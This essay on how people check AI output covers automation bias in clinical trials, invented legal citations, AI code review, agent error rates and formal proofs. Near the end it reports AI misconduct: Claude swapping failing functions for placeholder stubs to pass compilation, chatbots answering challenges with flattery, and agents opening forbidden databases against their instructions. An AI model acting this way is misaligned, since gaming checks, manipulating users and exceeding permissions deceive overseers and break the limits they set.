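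*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis with generative AI only, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Newer models have therefore not removed the problem, though the second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

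A person using a model can also do worse than the model alone by ignoring its correct output. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, of the 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model spent 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 seconds for the others. The differences in score and time between the two groups of physicians could both be due to chance.

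Physicians in Pakistan gained much more in a trial reported by the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The 58 physicians trained in using AI scored 71% with GPT-4o, while those who used conventional online resources scored 43%. The model again scored higher alone than with a physician. However, the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation. A check that lowers the average score may still be worthwhile if it catches the most dangerous mistakes, so a hospital would need to know which errors the physicians corrected as well as how many.

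### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used software to help make decisions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained the bias as a result of limited attention. People tend to give less of their attention to a system that seems to be working.

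An experiment with mammograms shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

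| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

The suggestions in this study were single ratings, so persuasive writing cannot explain the result. Many people think fluent text makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. One reason to believe it is that people who are unsure often write vaguely or leave gaps, which can show a reader what to check. The three false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation had no vague wording or gaps.

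There is better evidence that the difficulty of verifying output matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong output more often.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, because the person checking seldom finds anything. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and a person who used to catch 80% of the errors now catches only 30%. The share of output with a missed error falls from 2% to 1.4%. The final work is only slightly better, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

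### Doctors given wrong answers

Researchers can measure how many errors people catch by planting the errors, so that they know which answers are wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this kind, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

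Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

The second group still had correct advice on half of its cases, so the averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well with correct advice, physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error, which would be respectable for a difficult task but well short of 80%. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians shown planted errors would have done better without advice.

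Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that a model had made by itself. They built a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Meta's Llama 4 Scout generated the answers in their experiment. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

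The published counts allow a closer look at the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | System's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The system was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, or about 34%. In 44 of the 92, the physician had already answered wrongly, and none of those decisions ended with the right answer.

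When the system contradicted a physician's right answer, the physician kept it nearly two thirds of the time. But physicians rejected the system's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where it would have helped them. The system alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, and here too the physicians and the system together did worse than that.

These were exam questions, and Llama 4 Scout is weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A physician treating a patient can look for errors by examining the patient or ordering a test, which a multiple-choice question does not allow, but may also have less time.

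### False citations in court

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is lawyers' errors with chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

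That finding suggests that the lawyers missed the errors because they avoided looking for them. Anyone with access to a legal database can search it to check whether a case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, began a database of such cases in April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave it as 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

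The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, but the count could also be falling because the errors have become harder to find. In February, the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer who confirms that a case exists but doesn't read the judgment will not notice an invented quotation from it.

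Most of the American cases involve people who were representing themselves. When Vaquill AI counted the US entries on 12 October 2026, they accounted for 885 of the 1,492, and lawyers for 587. A person without a lawyer may not know where to look up a case, or how to tell whether it supports their argument.

Some lawyers repeated the mistake after someone had pointed it out. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. Osler mentions that a firm acting for Anthropic used the company's own model, Claude, to format its citations in April 2025, and that Claude introduced errors into them.

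### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that enforces the conditions for welfare payments. The contract cost 440,000 Australian dollars, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

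Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He said he knew at once that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". He alerted journalists, and correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows one of them asking officials about the false references. Rudge found the error without any special method because he knew the field well enough to be suspicious, but most readers of a government report don't know its field that well.

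The revised version disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which does not describe the corrections.

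### What the known cases leave out

Charlotin's database cannot show how often lawyers miss errors, because it doesn't include the errors they caught before filing or those nobody noticed. It also doesn't record how many filings people prepared with AI. Its 2,334 cases would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, but nearly 5% of 50,000. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

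Harmless errors also tend to go uncounted. A court has little reason to discuss a wrong page number, and people are unlikely to write to a newspaper about a false reference in a report that no one uses. The known cases are therefore probably more serious than the average missed error.

These cases involve two different failures. In *Mata*, people did not carry out the check they should have, and Deloitte says the same happened there. The physicians in the experiments looked at the output and still accepted wrong answers. Requiring lawyers to confirm every citation could prevent the first kind of failure but have little effect on the second.

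An audit of finished work can find errors that no one has complained about. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University examined the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found, according to The Decoder, that the rate of made-up references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Authors and peer reviewers had evidently let these references through, though reviewers may not look up every one.

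People made many errors in references before chatbots existed. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, told Nature that citations already had "so many inaccuracies", such as misspelled names and wrong dates. He regards invented works as a different problem. They are worse for a reader who wants to consult the source, but easier to detect than a real paper cited for something it doesn't say.

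### Ways to improve checking

#### Links to sources

Links to sources should make errors easier to catch. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether each source supported the system's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they judged that no source supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

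Sources also helped physicians correct their own errors. When the physician was wrong and the system right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time with a source that seemed to support it and 34% of the time without one. The system was right more often when it had a supportive source, but physicians had little protection against a wrong answer that a source seemed to support.

The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Some wrong answers were probably more believable than others, and believable answers may be easier to find support for. The numbers are also small.

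The physicians in this study had to rate every source, which most users never do. Links can make an answer look well researched to someone who doesn't open them, as the footnotes probably did for readers of Deloitte's report. Searching also doesn't guarantee a true answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

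#### Explanations

Explanations may not help people catch more of an AI's errors, though many designers hoped they would. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but people can improve by accepting more of the AI's correct answers without getting better at rejecting the wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested more directly whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

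#### Warnings about doubtful answers

Marking the answers most likely to be wrong has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families.

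The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused among physicians in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. The researchers introduced the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is impossible to tell which helped.

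The traffic light rated a whole recommendation. A reader of a long summary would benefit more from a mark beside each doubtful sentence, but this trial did not test such marks. The signal came from other models rather than from ChatGPT's own statement of confidence. This was probably wise, because the confidence scores that Kim and colleagues collected were high even for wrong answers. In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

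#### Answering first

People who write down their own answer before they see the model's have something to compare it with. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Physicians in both groups made better diagnoses than those who used conventional resources, but neither group did clearly better than the AI alone.

Answering before seeing the system's output does not give people knowledge they lack. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, and those who started with the wrong answer never corrected it when the system was also wrong. Answering first also saves no time, because the person still has to do the task. It makes more sense for a diagnosis, where the aim is to be right, than for a routine summary meant to save time.

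#### Training and experience

Planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of training. They might have done worse without it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. There is better evidence that experience helps. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. That experience takes years to gain, and a firm cannot provide it in a short course on AI.

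#### Dividing the work

A person can also do one part of a task and leave another to the model. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than other pairs, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the model. The researchers warn that this is only an association. The 2024 review found just three experiments in which people and AI were assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

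#### Attention from other people

Organisations can make careful checking more or less likely. Axios reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who failed to check text written by AI, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If a manager counts finished documents but never looks for mistakes, staff have little reason to check carefully.

Arguing with a chatbot is a poor substitute for an independent check. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model's replies used persuasion techniques such as flattery. Researchers have called this "persuasion bombing".

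### When does checking cost less than doing the work?

Checking is quick when a person can compare the output with something that settles the matter. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or so, and whether a quotation appears in the judgment almost as quickly. Deciding whether the judgment supports her argument takes longer because she has to read it. To find out whether the model missed a better case, she has to do the research herself. A single brief can therefore contain some claims that are quick to check and others that take as long to check as to write.

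A physician can quickly check the dose in a draft note against the prescription. But to check a suggested diagnosis, she has to consider the symptoms and the alternatives, which is the work of making a diagnosis. The experiments with planted errors mostly tested this second kind of check, so their low catch rates should not be applied to someone comparing figures in two documents.

An assumed catch rate of 80% is optimistic for tasks that depend on judgement. If the person in the worked decision caught only 34% of the wrong drafts, as the physicians did with wrong dermatology answers, the loss above which working by hand saves time would fall from 1,910 minutes to about 620. The 15 minutes allowed for checking may also be too short. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

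Checking is most likely to be worthwhile when an expert asks for a draft she could have written herself, or when anyone asks for something they can test directly, such as a quotation or a piece of code. When a person can confirm a fact only by looking it up, as with Kalai's birthday, they would do better to use the model to find a source.

The case is harder when the model is better at the task than the person checking it. The physicians in the dermatology study were right 82.6% of the time with the system's help, but would have been right about 87.5% of the time had they accepted all its answers. A clinic could reasonably decide to overrule such a system less often. But it would first have to test the system and its own staff on the same questions, and find out whether the additional errors its staff would miss could seriously harm a patient.

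## What can be done when there is more output than people can check?

Language models now produce some kinds of work, especially computer code, faster than the people responsible can review it. An organisation can test the output with software, have a second model review it, have people read a random sample, or hold back whatever nobody has checked.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that, in June 2025, set a target for its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the program. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

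By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handled the extra work mainly with AI reviewers:

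| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the percentages and the total cover the same months, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

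This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and his co-authors reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But it is much weaker evidence that the lost reviews didn't matter, because neither measure would detect a bug that takes a year to appear, or code that works but is hard for the next developer to change.

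### How errors accumulate in agents

A person can review a pull request as a single piece of work, but an agent may take 100 steps before anyone sees a result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 right in only about 37% of tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To succeed in 90% of tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

However, errors are often not independent, and then average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how often an agent completes the whole task. Suppose an agent always gets 99 steps of a 100-step task right and always fails the other one. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it never completes a task. If it instead misunderstands one request in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and does all the other tasks perfectly, its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks.

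The calculation also assumes that every wrong step stays wrong. Agents can correct themselves, for instance by rewriting a program that fails to run. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage, the chance that no error remains after 100 independent steps is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰

| Share of errors repaired | Tasks with no remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
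| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% |

Self-correction therefore makes long tasks far more practical than they would be at a 37% success rate. But an agent can also "correct" something that was right. If the agent that repairs 80% of its errors also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, its success rate falls from 82% to about 50%.

An agent can correct itself most reliably when something outside the model reveals the error, such as a program crash or a missing file. If the agent puts the wrong year for Adam Kalai's dissertation into a report, nothing crashes, and it may use that year in every later step.

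People still do much of the correcting. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks does not show how often the agent could have finished alone. Someone also has to be available to intervene while the agent works. Axios notes that AI's boosters still insist on "a human in the loop", but that autonomous agents are making it less clear what the loop is and where people fit into it.

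### Software tests

In some kinds of work, a computer can check far more than any person could read. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner wanted to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and in 11 days they added more than a million lines.

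Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old, but he could not have read all of it. He relied mostly on Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million assertions, each comparing something the program does with what it should do. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so he could run the same ones on both versions. He accepted the translation only when it passed all of them on every type of computer Bun supports, and he made sure none had been skipped.

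The new version passed a million assertions but still broke at least 19 things that had worked before. In one case, one line of code both checked a value and added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was no longer added. In another, Claude had filled in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects exceeded it. A third error put a stray "r" after the names of software packages on the screen. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

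This is a fairly good record for such a large change. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old one, which people had spent years writing and reviewing. But he published the count less than two months after accepting the translation, before the new version's full release, so there may be more to find. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it was already running on the new version.

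A model can also pass a test without doing the work. When Claude had to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but do nothing useful. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stubs stopped appearing within a few hours.

Translating a program suits this method unusually well, because the old version defines the right behaviour and the tests already exist. For a new program, someone has to decide what it should do and write the tests. If a model writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same mistake about what the program should do.

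Tests also cover only what people run them on. Shaw gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent its customers a faulty configuration file in July 2024 and caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. By her summary, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night.

### Mathematical proofs

Unlike a test, which tries particular cases, a proof covers every case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation that set the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

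Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean check.

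OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. The errors in the three manuscripts were therefore not independent.

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the Lean code, but someone still has to confirm that the code means the same as the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines a proof OpenAI announced in September about equations that describe fluid flow. In one step, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code establishes. The study concludes that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

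The result may still hold despite the mismatch. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

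Lean also can't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

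Few other kinds of work can be checked as strictly as a Lean proof. For example, Lean can't verify that a summary of a contract includes everything a client would want to know.

### A second model as checker

A second model can review almost any text, including work that no test covers. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers examined 84% of pull requests by the end of the study period. That figure doesn't measure how often the reviewers were right, and the researchers write that such reviewers "are only beginning to be evaluated".

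In Sumner's translation, one copy of Claude wrote the code for each piece of work and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught some serious bugs. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but it would have released a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then released it again.

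Sumner describes several errors that the reviewers caught, but he doesn't report what share of all errors they found. At least two reviewers examined every line as Claude first wrote it, so some of the 19 faults probably got past them as well as the tests.

The value of another reviewer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 12% get past both. Withholding the writer's reasoning removes one cause of shared errors, because the reviewer can't adopt a mistaken justification it never sees. Withholding it doesn't help when the writer and reviewers are copies of the same model, with the same gap in their training. Using a model from another company might help, though its training text will overlap with theirs.

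A firm could measure this by giving both reviewers 100 old changes with known bugs and counting the bugs that neither finds. It should also include some sound changes, because a reviewer that objects to every change will catch every bug but waste people's time on false alarms.

False objections matter because people have to deal with them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The survey found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. It also doesn't show that AI reviewers make the problem worse, because interviews suggested that teams may adopt them in response to a growing volume of code.

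### Spot checks

A firm that cannot read everything can read a random sample. If 5% of the output is wrong, a person who checks 30 random items will find no errors 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). To bring that chance below 5%, they would need to check 59 items. If only 1% of the output is wrong, they would need 299.

These figures assume that the person recognises every error in the sample. If they catch only 34% of errors, as the physicians did with wrong dermatology answers, they will find none in 30 items about 60% of the time. Checking a few items thoroughly against the original documents is therefore better than skimming many.

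The sample also has to be random. If staff choose the shortest documents, or the ones that look suspicious, they can't use the result to estimate how often the rest are wrong. Checking suspicious documents is still a good way to find errors, but staff should do it separately.

A spot check measures the error rate but doesn't correct the items that nobody reads. If 500 of a firm's 10,000 summaries are wrong, someone who checks 59 summaries will find about three of the errors. The other 497 will remain unless those three reveal a common cause that the firm can search for, such as a misread abbreviation. It is therefore worth finding out why each error happened as well as counting it.

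Sampling is also likely to miss rare, disastrous errors. If one item in 10,000 would ruin a firm, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including it. A law firm with 1,000 contract summaries, 50 of them for very large deals, should have someone check all 50 and a random sample of the rest.

### Holding output back

An organisation can also release only as much as it can check. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae. OpenAI was more cautious later that month with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is keeping the proof private until its members are convinced it is correct. Secrecy protects readers from a false result, but mathematicians complain that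 it makes needless errors more likely because fewer people can look for them.

When a business holds work back, it loses some of the speed that the model was supposed to provide. He and his colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company decides in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and sets targets for how many of the other changes people review and how thoroughly. A change to the colour of a button might need only automated tests, while a change to how the program handles payments would wait for a person to review it. That way, what goes unreviewed doesn't depend on how busy each reviewer is.

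### Agents that exceed their instructions

All these methods are ways to find incorrect work. But an agent can also do its work correctly and take an action it had no permission to take. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents acted outside the limits of their tasks.

An agent might open a database that its instructions forbid it to open, even after mentioning the rule in its written reasoning. In the ordinary sense, it has knowingly broken a rule, though people disagree about whether a language model can know anything. This isn't a hallucination, because the agent need not have stated anything false. It isn't mere imprecision either, because an inexact tool gives a result that is somewhat off, while this agent may produce exactly the report its user wanted. Tests, a second model and a spot check could all miss the violation if they examined only the report.

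Claude's stubs were a milder and more ambiguous case. Sumner describes them as a misinterpretation of his request, and a clearer instruction stopped them. A clearer instruction is less likely to help when an agent has already disregarded a clear one. The user then has to block the agent's access to the database and check the record of what the agent did as well as its report.
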